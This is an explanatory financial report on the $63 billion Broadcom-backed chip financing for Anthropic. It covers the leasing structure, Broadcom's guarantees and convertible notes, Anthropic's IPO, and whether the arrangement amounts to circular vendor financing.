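# The $63 billion Broadcom–Anthropic chip financing and the concerns about vendor financing and circularity

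## The $63 billion deal and how it works

On 26 October 2026, three American banks, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley, and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for AI chips. A new company, which exists only for this transaction, will borrow the money, buy the chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Deliveries will start in 2027. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL, ranked the arrangement among the largest debt deals of the AI build-out.

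Lenders finance aircraft and ships in much the same way. The October deal might have drawn less comment if Broadcom, the seller, had not guaranteed an amount equal to the senior part of the debt. Broadcom earns revenue from the sale but also bears some of the risk that its customer cannot pay. Analysts and reporters therefore asked whether chip makers were paying for their own sales, and who would lose money if demand for AI fell short of the forecasts on which the borrowing was based.

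### The companies involved

Broadcom, based in Palo Alto, sells semiconductors and infrastructure software. Its main AI business is custom chips, which it calls XPUs and develops with large customers to meet their specific needs. Alphabet and Meta buy such chips partly to depend less on Nvidia, the market leader, and Broadcom also has supply agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. Broadcom projects about $115 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion the following year. Anthropic stands to become the chip design business's largest customer in 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

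Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, has developed several generations of its AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), with Broadcom. In October, Broadcom and the lenders referred only to "XPU AI accelerators", but Broadcom's wider supply agreement with Anthropic is for TPUs, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same hardware here. Google is not among the companies that announced the financing.

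Anthropic's accounts help to explain why lenders might want more than its promise to pay. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 exceeded $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier, The Next Web reported. Losses also grew, from $8.3 billion in 2024 to roughly five times as much in 2025. Revenue could cover a very large rent bill if it keeps growing at that rate, but lenders who expect to wait years for repayment have to consider what happens if growth stops.

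The three banks are arranging the senior loans, which means they settle the terms and bring in lenders, often putting up part of the money themselves. Morgan Stanley was also one of the banks working at the time on Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Blackstone, which describes itself as the world's largest alternative asset manager, manages nearly $1.4 trillion for clients, investing in property, private companies, loans and other assets. Its lending in the October deal is riskier than the banks' senior loans.

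### From loan to rent

The parties outlined the structure in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for a single transaction, borrows the money and owns the chips. The loans are therefore on the SPV's books, not Anthropic's or Broadcom's. Its lenders have a claim on the chips without having to compete with a larger business's other creditors.

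The SPV uses the borrowed money to buy XPUs from Broadcom, along with the networking equipment that links large numbers of chips together. Because the SPV pays Broadcom, Broadcom does not have to wait for Anthropic to pay over several years. The SPV then leases the equipment to Anthropic and uses the rent to pay the lenders interest and repay the loans. Deliveries start only in 2027, so the SPV has no obvious need for the full $63 billion on the first day. The parties did not publish the rent, the interest rates, the length of the lease or a schedule for drawing the money.

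The deal's critics are concerned with what happens if Anthropic stops paying rent. The lenders can then have the chips, which serve as collateral, sold or leased to another user. The proceeds go to the lenders in a fixed order. Holders of first-lien debt, also called senior debt, are repaid first. Holders of second-lien debt, also called junior debt, receive only what remains after the senior lenders have recovered their money, so they usually charge a higher interest rate.

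Besides the collateral, the deal includes what Broadcom calls "residual value support", usually called a residual value guarantee. If Anthropic defaults and the chips are worth too little, Broadcom must cover a contractually defined shortfall, up to an amount equivalent to the first-lien debt. Reuters treated this as a significant guarantee for the senior lenders. The junior lenders have no comparable promise in the announced terms and depend on the rent and the chips.

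The deal's structure is easier to see in a smaller purchase. Suppose a baker needs a $63,000 delivery van, and no bank will lend her the whole sum on her own credit. The dealer, who wants the sale, finds a bank that will lend her $43,500 if he guarantees the loan, and an investor who will lend the other $19,500 at a higher rate without a guarantee. The dealer gets his $63,000 and the baker gets her van. He owes nothing under the guarantee if she keeps up her payments.

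Suppose the bakery fails before she repays anything. If the used van sells for $50,000, the bank recovers its $43,500, the investor gets the remaining $6,500 and loses the rest of the investment, and the dealer pays nothing. If the van sells for $30,000, the bank takes all of it, the dealer pays the bank the missing $13,500, and the investor gets nothing. The dealer has in effect sold a $63,000 van for $49,500, but he learns this only after recording the sale at full price.

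The October deal works in roughly the same way, with billions in place of thousands and an SPV between the dealer and the baker. But the comparison leaves out some important points. By the time of a default, Anthropic's rent would probably have paid off part of the debt, reducing the sum at stake. AI chips can lose value quickly as newer models arrive, however, so the potential loss depends heavily on whether the debt shrinks faster than the resale price. A baker can also fail while other bakers and florists still need vans, whereas a slump severe enough to stop Anthropic's rent would probably hit other AI companies too, and they are the natural buyers of its used chips. Broadcom could then face a claim under its guarantee just as its new orders were dwindling.

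In vendor financing, a seller lends to its customer, or guarantees the customer's debt, so that the customer can buy its products. The dealer in the example does this, and so does Broadcom. Critics use a narrower and more hostile term, circular financing, for deals in which a supplier's money or credit supports a customer whose spending then returns to the supplier as revenue. Under the terms announced in October, Broadcom contributes its credit by backing the senior loans, but lends the SPV no cash. Lenders advance money partly because of that backing, and the SPV spends the money on Broadcom's products.

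Broadcom's guarantee affects how much the deal proves about demand. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth" in AI computing. The lenders did agree to provide a great deal of money, but most of it is senior debt backed by Broadcom's guarantee, so banks are partly judging Broadcom when they decide to lend. The junior debt is a better test of Tan's claim because its lenders rely only on Anthropic's rent and the chips.

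### How the total divides

Broadcom and the lenders published the $63 billion total but not the size of its parts. Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter who put the first-lien debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. That would leave about $19.5 billion of second-lien debt. Other reports put the senior loans at about $42 billion, or two thirds of the total, which would leave about $21 billion of junior debt.

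The joint announcement confirms neither figure, and Broadcom did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The lower figure may be a rounding of "two thirds", or it may date from another stage of the talks, but there is no public explanation. Reuters' figure is the better one to use because it has a stated basis and a percentage that agrees with it. Broadcom's guarantee matches the first lien, so the choice of figure changes the guarantee by about $1.5 billion but doesn't affect the deal's structure.

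Two unrelated sums in the same story also come to about $42 billion, which is a more serious source of confusion. The first is the up to $42 billion of convertible notes, debt that can turn into Anthropic shares, that Broadcom agreed to accept from Anthropic. Anthropic would owe this debt to Broadcom or to a financing partner that Broadcom chooses, whereas the SPV owes the senior loans to banks and other lenders. The second sum is not a debt but an estimate by Bank of America analysts of Broadcom's worst-case loss.

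It is harder to establish how much of the $63 billion the lenders had made a binding commitment to lend by 26 October. The announcement refers generally to "committed financing" from all four firms, then describes the banks as "arranging" the first lien and Blackstone as the "sole provider of the committed portion" of the second. The phrase about Blackstone most naturally means that some of the second lien did not yet have a committed lender. Neither Broadcom nor Blackstone said how large the committed portion was.

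The senior loans may not be fully committed either, because the banks are described as "arranging" them. A bank that arranges a loan may underwrite it, agreeing to lend whatever other lenders do not, or may promise only its best efforts to find lenders. If the three banks underwrote the whole first lien, firm commitments came to at least $43.5 billion plus Blackstone's undisclosed share; otherwise, the minimum is lower. The announced terms do not support a more exact figure, and the common statement that the four firms "will provide" $63 billion is slightly stronger than the announced wording.

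### From the April agreement to Anthropic's listing

The October deal pays for part of a purchase that the companies had planned months before. Broadcom disclosed the plan to the US securities regulator on 6 April 2026 in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). It had signed long-term agreements with Google to develop and supply TPUs through 2031, and Anthropic was to expand to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom. The industry measures computing capacity by the electrical power it draws, and one gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear plant. The expansion was conditional on Anthropic's success. Access was to begin in 2027, which matches the delivery date in the October announcement.

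The first large financing followed in June, providing $35 billion for an expected one gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic, Reuters reported. It was the first transaction of the AI XPV Platform, a programme launched by Broadcom, Blackstone and Apollo, another large investment firm, to finance chips for AI laboratories. The programme aims to enable more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Jim Zelter, the president of Apollo, said that the firm's investment reflected conviction in "Broadcom's technology leadership and Anthropic's frontier roadmap". Apollo and Blackstone also had a backstop from Broadcom of up to $29 billion, about 83% of the total. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that this backstop allowed the senior debt to get investment-grade ratings, which lowered the cost of borrowing.

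At the June price of $35 billion a gigawatt, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 gigawatts, or roughly half of what Anthropic planned in April. This is a rough estimate, because the parties gave no capacity figure in October and the price of the equipment may have changed.

In August Bloomberg reported that Broadcom was in talks about a second, larger financing for Anthropic "and other companies". It could total as much as $100 billion, with about $30 billion of junior debt and $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt. Broadcom would guarantee part of the senior debt. Apollo and Blackstone were both in the talks, and the money might arrive in stages. On 2 October, The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60B financing package to fund AI chips* (2026) gave a lower total of $60 billion, still for Anthropic and others.

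The deal announced on 26 October was smaller than the August plan and differed in other ways. The chips were for Anthropic alone. Apollo was no longer among the lead lenders, and three banks had joined them. Broadcom's guarantee now equalled the full first lien, whereas Bloomberg's sources had described a partial guarantee. Junior debt made up a similar share of both versions, at 30% to 33% of the sums under discussion in August and, on Reuters' figures, 31% of the October deal. The smaller total could mean that lenders wanted less exposure or that Broadcom had split a larger programme into stages, as Bloomberg's sources had said it might, and the public terms are consistent with either explanation.

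Anthropic filed for its IPO on the same day as the financing announcement. Reuters had already reported the prospectus's contents, including the convertible notes, on 1 October. On 27 October Broadcom made a regulatory filing under the item for direct financial obligations and off-balance-sheet arrangements, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026).

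No change to the terms of the October deal had become public by early December 2026, but the position of the tenant, Anthropic, had changed. In early November it was uncertain whether Anthropic could list that month. Four people familiar with investor discussions described doubts about the timetable in Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). The company went ahead on 10 November, offering 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). About 24 million of the shares came from existing shareholders and the rest from the company.

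The final price was $83, above the top of that range. The shares opened on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, still 17% above the IPO price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). At $83 a share, that implies about 980 million shares, so demand was strong enough for Anthropic and its banks to sell well over the number first proposed.

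Anthropic has just raised more than the whole value of the October deal, so it is less likely to miss rent payments in the first years. That is somewhat reassuring for the SPV's lenders, whose repayment depends on the rent. But Anthropic has many other uses for the cash, and its commitments exceed the proceeds. A five-year lease of TPU capacity alone commits it to $125.2 billion, according to the prospectus that Reuters described in KSL. The convertible notes could finance about a third of that sum. Anthropic had not expected to sell any of the notes until its IPO was complete, which it now is.

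## What the company filings disclose about Broadcom's role

Broadcom sells the chips in the June and October deals and guarantees part of the debt that pays for them. It has also agreed, under a separate contract, to accept Anthropic's convertible notes in place of cash rent. US securities law required both companies to publish many of the terms. Broadcom disclosed them in its quarterly reports and its filing of 27 October. Anthropic's main disclosure is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October with 33 exhibits, many of them contracts, and filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later.

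Companies can be sued for false statements in these filings, so the figures deserve more trust than those unnamed bankers give reporters. But the filings vary greatly in detail. Broadcom described the June guarantee to its shareholders in a single paragraph, while Anthropic published the full contract for the notes with parts blacked out.

| Contract | What Broadcom agreed to do | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
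| Note purchase agreement, effective 31 March 2026 | Accept convertible notes from Anthropic in place of rent | $42 billion of notes |
| June deal | Back Anthropic's lease payments | $29 billion |
| October deal | Cover a shortfall if Anthropic defaults and the racks are worth too little | An amount equal to the first-lien debt, about $43.5 billion on Reuters' figure |

### The sale and the lease

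The June deal came too late to affect Broadcom's accounts for the quarter that ended on 3 May 2026, so Broadcom described it in a note on later events. On 8 June, Broadcom "arranged for an investor partner to take on" agreements to buy AI racks (cabinets of chips and supporting equipment) and the leases under which a customer would use them. The SPV buys these racks, and the lenders could have sold them after a default. Broadcom did not name the partner or the customer, but Apollo named itself, Blackstone and Anthropic in an announcement the next day.

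Broadcom's wording implies that the purchase agreements and leases already existed when the investors took them over. A leasing company usually finds its own tenant and then orders the equipment, but Broadcom seems to have had the tenant and the orders before looking for investors to own the racks. That gives it a larger role in the June deal than a supplier filling an order would have, even without counting its guarantee.

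Broadcom estimated that its five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of revenue in the May quarter, up from 40% a year earlier, and warned that losing any one of them could materially harm its business. Anthropic is on course to become the largest customer of Broadcom's chip design business, so a default would trigger the guarantees and Broadcom would also lose orders.

Anthropic's main obligation is $125.2 billion in rent under a five-year lease of TPU capacity. That averages about $25 billion a year, more than half of its annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. In April, the planned expansion still depended on Anthropic's commercial success. A lease gives it much less room to cut back, because a tenant normally owes rent even if its sales fall.

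The rent has to cover both what the SPVs borrow and the interest. The June and October deals total about $98 billion. If the $125.2 billion in lease payments covers the racks in both deals, about $27 billion remains for interest and other costs, which is plausible for five-year loans of this kind. But Reuters did not report which leases the $125.2 billion includes, so the figures may fit only by coincidence.

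### How the guarantees work

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, describes the debt behind the June guarantee. Investors committed $34.5 billion, which the companies rounded to $35 billion. Broadcom supports $30 billion of senior debt and none of the remaining $4.5 billion, whose holders rely on Anthropic's rent and the racks. The lenders pay out the money as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

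Each delivery increases Broadcom's exposure, because it adds to the rent that Anthropic owes over the following five years and that Broadcom backs. Each rent payment reduces that exposure. Broadcom put the maximum at $29 billion, less than the $30 billion of debt it supports. It did not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that Anthropic will have paid rent on the earliest racks before the last ones arrive.

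Broadcom's operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the May quarter. At that rate, the company would need a little over eight months to generate enough cash to cover the June maximum. Broadcom could probably pay such a claim without failing itself, which is why lenders value its promise, but the payment would be large enough to matter to shareholders.

For the October deal, Broadcom disclosed a formula. 董 (2026), in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, a Chinese-language summary of American press reports, gave the terms that Bloomberg had found in Broadcom's filing. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must make up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amounts and whatever the racks fetch:

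*Broadcom's payment = (72.5% × outstanding lease amounts) − proceeds from the racks*

If the racks sell for more than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays nothing. Suppose Anthropic defaults with $60 billion outstanding and the racks sell for $30 billion. The guaranteed level is 72.5% of $60 billion, or $43.5 billion. The sale covers $30 billion of that, and Broadcom pays the other $13.5 billion. If the SPV's debt is also $60 billion, the junior lenders lose the remaining $16.5 billion.

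The junior lenders therefore protect both Broadcom and the banks. In this example, the racks could sell for 27.5% less than the outstanding amount, a loss of $16.5 billion, before Broadcom owed anything. Broadcom would bear all of any loss beyond that.

The $43.5 billion in the example matches Reuters' figure for the total first-lien debt. This suggests the parties sized the senior loans for a lease balance that would peak near $60 billion. The match is also consistent with the joint announcement, in which Broadcom promised support equivalent to the first lien. However, the inference rests on two separate press reports, and Broadcom may have calculated the figures differently.

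The value of the 72.5% share depends on what counts as an "outstanding lease amount". Future rent includes interest that the lenders have not yet earned, so the remaining payments total more than the debt. If an SPV owed $60 billion but expected $70 billion of rent, 72.5% of the rent would be almost $51 billion, well above the first lien. The announced limit suggests either that the contract excludes future interest or that a separate cap applies. 董's summary does not specify which.

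Regular rent payments lower the most that Broadcom could owe, but they may not lower what it would actually pay, because the racks can also lose value over time. If Anthropic defaults after paying the balance down from $60 billion to $30 billion, the guaranteed level is $21.75 billion. If the racks then sell for $15 billion, Broadcom pays $6.75 billion, half as much as in the earlier example. But if newer chips have pushed the price down to $8 billion, Broadcom pays $13.75 billion, slightly more than in that example.

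Rack deliveries under the October deal begin in 2027, so Broadcom has little or no exposure under that guarantee yet. Its maximum guarantee under the June deal is 84% of the money raised. The October guarantee is 69% of the total, based on Reuters' figures, but is about 50% larger in dollars.

Broadcom told investors that it thought a payment on the October guarantee was unlikely, according to 董. Its opinion carries some weight because it knows Anthropic's plans better than most outsiders do, but it also had a reason to sound confident about its own promise. The banks wanted more reassurance. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to 董, that in the final weekend of talks Hock Tan offered them stronger protection against losses.

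### Taking over the lease or selling the racks

After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Its note on the June deal lists both remedies and states that they would reduce its maximum exposure. If the racks are sold, the proceeds go to the investors first, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall for the senior lenders, up to the limit.

If Broadcom took over the lease from Anthropic, it would owe the rent and could presumably recover some of it by letting another company use the racks. Taking over the lease would spread Broadcom's cost over the remaining term and avoid putting a gigawatt of used chips on the market all at once. Google would be the natural company to use the racks, since it designs TPUs and already runs very large numbers of them.

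The drawback of a takeover is that a tenant normally owes the full rent, including the part that repays the junior lenders, to whom Broadcom has promised nothing. Broadcom would therefore have the most reason to choose a takeover when it had another user ready. If nobody would pay close to Anthropic's rent for the racks, a quick sale and a single payment could cost Broadcom less.

It is unclear whether Broadcom has the same choice in the October deal. 董 described the formula in terms of what the racks sell for and did not mention a right to take over the lease. Without that right, Broadcom would depend more on the price of used TPUs in the months after a default.

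### The convertible notes

The note purchase agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, more than two months before the June deal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, described its terms from the exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees under an equipment lease. Anthropic can cover those fees with up to $42 billion in notes, and Broadcom pays out none of that money in cash.

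If the subsidiary owes $1 billion for a quarter, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note for that amount and keep its cash. The note covers that quarter's rent, but Anthropic must repay the $1 billion later, with interest. Unlike the money from a bank loan, the notes can be used only to pay for Broadcom's equipment.

The notes carry 9% annual interest if Anthropic issues them in normal conditions and 13% if it issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Each quarter, the interest due is added to the principal instead of being paid in cash, so later interest accrues on the larger sum. If Anthropic issued $10 billion of notes at once at 9%, it would owe $10.225 billion after three months and about $10.93 billion after a year. At 13%, it would owe about $11.36 billion after a year. A year's interest on the full $42 billion at 9% would be about $3.9 billion.

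These terms are expensive for Anthropic. Even the junior lenders in the June deal, who have no guarantee, accepted 8.5%, and holders of convertible debt usually accept lower interest because they may profit from the shares. In return, Anthropic can run the chips and earn money from them before it has to pay the rent.

Conversion would make Broadcom a shareholder, though probably a small one. At the valuation of about $2 trillion that Anthropic briefly reached on its first day of trading, $42 billion is about 2% of the company. Broadcom's influence over Anthropic comes mainly from its contracts, and the shares would not add much control. According to the registration statement, a special class of stock held by the founders' company has 50.1% of the general voting power, and strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

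Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, told investors that the company was helping two leading AI labs "bridge the gap between their current cash flow" and their upfront investments, SiliconANGLE reported. Tan said Broadcom was considering residual value guarantees and described them as contingent liabilities, which a company pays only if a specified problem occurs.

That description fits the guarantees but not the notes. Broadcom extends credit to Anthropic as soon as Anthropic issues a note, whether or not anything goes wrong later. Broadcom hands over no cash, but it goes without rent it would otherwise have collected and bears the risk that Anthropic never pays. In October, Anthropic expected to issue no notes before its IPO, so at that point Broadcom had committed to lend but had not yet made a loan.

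### Whether notes can pay the SPVs' lenders

The notes cover fees that Anthropic's subsidiary owes to Broadcom, but in the June and October deals an SPV owns the racks and collects the rent. The SPV's lenders expect cash, which a note from Anthropic would not provide. Neither Rijo nor Reuters explained whether Anthropic may pay an SPV's rent with notes, or who would pay the lenders in cash if it did.

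On the narrowest reading, the notes apply only to equipment that Broadcom itself leases to Anthropic. Anthropic would then pay the SPVs all their rent in cash, and the notes would cover less rent each time an SPV took over another lease. Anthropic might never come close to the $42 billion limit.

Alternatively, Broadcom could pay the SPV in cash and take a note from Anthropic in exchange. The ban on cash would then mean only that Anthropic never receives the money itself. Broadcom also has the right to name a financing partner, which could provide the cash instead. Reuters' comparison of the notes with the $125.2 billion lease fits this broader reading, but Reuters may only be comparing their size.

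Paying Anthropic's rent in exchange for a note would increase Broadcom's risk. Suppose Broadcom paid $1 billion of rent to the October SPV and took a note for the same amount. The outstanding lease balance would fall by $1 billion, which would lower the guaranteed level by $725 million, but Anthropic would now owe Broadcom $1 billion directly. Broadcom's total exposure would therefore rise by $275 million, whereas it would fall by $725 million if Anthropic paid the rent with its own cash.

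### What a default would set off

Broadcom has some security of its own. In April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, in connection with the convertible debt, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic cannot freely spend this money. The article doesn't give the balance or the events that would require a further deposit, so it is unclear how much of Broadcom's risk the account covers.

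Anthropic also warned that certain defaults, whether on payments or other contractual duties, could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due at once and limit its ability to pay with the notes. A company struggling to pay one quarter's rent might then owe several years' rent just as it lost access to the credit it had arranged to cover it.

Lenders and landlords often insist on terms like these because a creditor that has to wait may find that other creditors have taken the remaining assets. The terms also make a sudden collapse more likely. Anthropic would have a strong reason to negotiate before it missed a payment, and Broadcom would have a strong reason to listen, since a default could lead to claims under Broadcom's guarantees.

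Anthropic may still be able to issue notes after a breach, because the 13% rate would have no purpose if it could issue none during a Breach Period. The contract therefore seems to allow for lesser breaches, which make borrowing more expensive, and more serious ones, which restrict it. The distinction would matter a great deal to Anthropic in a bad year.

### Anthropic's warning about conflicts of interest

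Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Broadcom's position as both hardware supplier and financing partner creates "potential conflicts of interest". These conflicts, and Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware, could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Broadcom has treated Anthropic badly. But the contracts show how such a conflict could arise.

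A much better TPU would help Broadcom's sales and Anthropic's models, but it would also reduce the resale value of the older racks that back Broadcom's guarantees. Broadcom has a financial interest in keeping those racks useful for as long as Anthropic owes rent on them. The AI XPV Platform is also meant for both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, so Broadcom may have to decide which to serve first when supplies are short.

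The guarantees could also distort Broadcom's judgement as a lender. If Anthropic were in trouble and Broadcom refused to lend it more, Broadcom might trigger a default that it, unlike an ordinary creditor, had promised to cover. Broadcom could therefore find it cheaper to accept another quarter's rent in notes, even if it doubted that Anthropic would ever repay them.

### Redacted prices and the missing total

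Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. Rijo found that the missing items include the price of each pod (a large group of connected chips) and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares. US rules allow a company to withhold information that it treats as private or confidential if it is not material to investors. Outsiders cannot work out how many chips the rent pays for, or how far their resale value would have to fall before Broadcom owed anything, without knowing the price of a pod. They also need the missing conversion prices to calculate how many shares Broadcom might receive.

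There is no known combined figure for Broadcom's exposure to Anthropic. The three ceilings total about $114.5 billion, but that sum is a poor guide to what Broadcom could lose. The two guarantees will probably peak at different times, selling the racks would recover some money, and the restricted account would cover part of any loss on the notes. If Anthropic can pay rent on the SPVs' racks with notes, the ceilings also overlap, because each note would replace rent that Broadcom already partly guarantees. But the sum excludes the orders Broadcom would lose if its largest chip customer failed.

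A better estimate would need the delivery and rent schedules for both deals, the balance of the restricted account, and the amount of notes Anthropic has issued. That amount may soon begin to change now that the IPO is complete.

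## Is the financing circular?

Because Broadcom has several roles in the deal, critics conclude that it is creating some of the demand for its own products, and that this demand would shrink if it stopped offering its credit.

### The critics' argument

Anthropic had a short record and less than $5 billion of revenue in 2025, so the argument is that lenders had little reason to trust it with $63 billion a year later. On this view, they lend because Broadcom backs the senior debt, and Anthropic gets chips it could not have financed alone.

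The SPV then pays Broadcom the full price, and Broadcom records the sale as revenue. Shareholders see rising sales and take them as evidence of demand for AI chips, although Broadcom's own promise helped bring about the sale.

Higher revenue makes Broadcom look like a stronger guarantor. Lenders then accept its guarantee on a larger deal, which pays for more chips and adds more revenue. Broadcom's maximum guarantee grew from $29 billion in June to about $43.5 billion in October. The cycle could continue as long as lenders trust Broadcom, even if Anthropic's customers wanted far less computing than the chips can supply.

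Critics rarely spell out all these steps. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, compared Broadcom with Nvidia, which has used its own finances to support chip sales. "Broadcom is having to follow suit," he told Reuters, in a story KSL carried on 1 October. In the same story, Robert Leitao, managing partner of Rothschild & Co, described "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies". Both men were discussing the convertible notes, almost four weeks before the October deal. Leitao's worry was also about concentration, and lenders can bet too much on two companies without the financing being circular.

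The Information had described the June deal as a risky attempt by Broadcom to boost demand for its chips, and a bigger gamble than Nvidia's because Broadcom has less money. 董 reported that unnamed critics were calling the model used in the October deal circular financing. 董 compared the $125.2 billion of rent that Anthropic owes with $42 billion of funding from Broadcom and $20 billion from Google, and concluded that money was moving among the parties in a closed loop.

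The timing gives the critics some support. Broadcom's agreement to accept notes took effect on 31 March, six days before it disclosed Anthropic's planned expansion to 3.5 gigawatts. Broadcom's credit was therefore available from the outset, rather than added later to rescue a troubled order. Anthropic (2026) attributed the expansion to customer demand, saying that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Both accounts can be true, because a company with fast-growing sales may still want its supplier to help pay for equipment.

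### One dollar of chip spending

Based on Reuters' figures, senior lenders provide 69 cents of each dollar the October SPV spends on chips, and junior lenders provide 31 cents. The SPV pays that dollar to Broadcom, which spends part of it on manufacturing and other costs and keeps the rest as profit. Anthropic gets to use the chips.

Anthropic then pays rent to the SPV, which passes it on to the lenders. None of it goes to Broadcom. If the October loans carried the main interest rates from the June deal, 5.75% on senior debt and 8.5% on junior debt, the average would be about 6.6%. Five equal yearly payments of 24 cents would repay the dollar with interest, about $1.21 in total. The actual total is probably somewhat higher because, according to 董, Hock Tan agreed to raise the interest rate during the final talks.

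Lenders pay Broadcom through the SPV, and Anthropic repays the lenders. Broadcom puts in no cash unless Anthropic defaults, so it is not being paid with its own money. The credit is circular, however. Broadcom's promise to pay if Anthropic defaults helps raise the money that becomes Broadcom's revenue, and that revenue makes Broadcom's next promise more credible.

The June and October deals provide about $98 billion, and Broadcom projects $345 billion of AI chip revenue over its 2027 and 2028 financial years. Even if all the financed purchases fell in those two years, Broadcom would depend on them for about 28% of that revenue. A lender who excluded them would still see fast growth in Broadcom's forecasts.

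That share could rise much higher. The AI XPV Platform's target is to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would cost about $700 billion at the June price, twice Broadcom's projected revenue. If the programme came close to its target with similar guarantees, most of Broadcom's AI sales could depend on its own credit. The rating agency Moody's has warned that the risk would increase if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time, KSL reported.

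### Sham sales, loans and guarantees

Critics call many arrangements "circular," but these differ greatly as evidence of demand. In a sham sale, two companies pass the same cash back and forth. For example, one pays $100 million for advertising it doesn't need, the other pays $100 million for software it never installs, and both report higher sales.

Nothing public suggests that the October deal is a sham. Outside lenders provide the money, and Broadcom has to deliver working racks. Anthropic also appears to be short of computing power. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and said this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company ordering chips only to flatter its supplier's accounts would have no reason to pay extra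 for short-term capacity.

The convertible notes work like a loan from a seller to its customer. The seller has delivered a real product but has not yet been paid. If the customer fails, the seller loses whatever it can't recover from the goods.

With a guarantee, outside lenders pay the seller at once, but the seller may later have to give some of the money back. The October deal works this way, with Broadcom's guarantee limited to about 69 cents per dollar borrowed. The lenders' participation is evidence that others besides Broadcom think the purchase makes sense, though the guaranteed senior loans are weaker evidence than the junior debt.

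If Anthropic uses the notes, part of the deal could become a loan from the seller. It is unclear whether the contract lets Broadcom pay an SPV's rent in exchange for notes. If it does, Broadcom would be paid for the chips with the lenders' money and later return some of that money to them by paying Anthropic's rent, thereby repaying debt that the SPV took on to buy the chips.

In that case, the critics' description would fit the cash as well as the credit. The notes would cover at most about 40 cents of the $1.21 in the example. The sale would still be real, because Anthropic would have the chips and would owe Broadcom the money at 9% interest. But Broadcom would have returned much of the price, and would recover it only if Anthropic repaid the notes or if the shares Broadcom received in exchange for them were worth enough.

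Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9% while it holds more than $100 billion in cash. If it began to issue large amounts of notes, that would suggest it was running low on cash or saving it for other bills.

Broadcom has also agreed to invest a relatively small amount of cash directly in Anthropic. Seven suppliers (Broadcom, AMD, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners) agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the IPO, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, leaving $6 billion for the other five. Anthropic can spend this money on anything, including rent. Even if Broadcom bought the entire $6 billion, its investment would equal less than 5% of the lease.

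### Would lenders finance the chips without Broadcom?

The first step in the critics' argument would fail if lenders had been willing to finance the chips without Broadcom's support. Epoch AI argued that outside investors will lend against an AI company's future revenue, citing the $4.5 billion of junior debt in the June deal, which investors bought without that support. These investors received 2.75 percentage points more interest than most of the senior lenders. Part of that gap compensates them for being repaid last, so Epoch AI treated the full gap as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth.

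An extra 2.75 percentage points of interest on the October deal's senior loans would initially cost about $1.2 billion a year, less than 2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If Broadcom's guarantee only lowered the interest rate, Anthropic could have bought the same chips without it at a slightly higher cost, and the charge of circularity would be weak.

The amount that lenders would provide is harder to judge. Investors who lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% might not have lent $34.5 billion at any rate that Anthropic would accept. Epoch AI said its conclusion depended on suppliers or other established companies backing part of the risk. It in effect accepted much of the first step in the critics' argument, but drew a more hopeful lesson from it.

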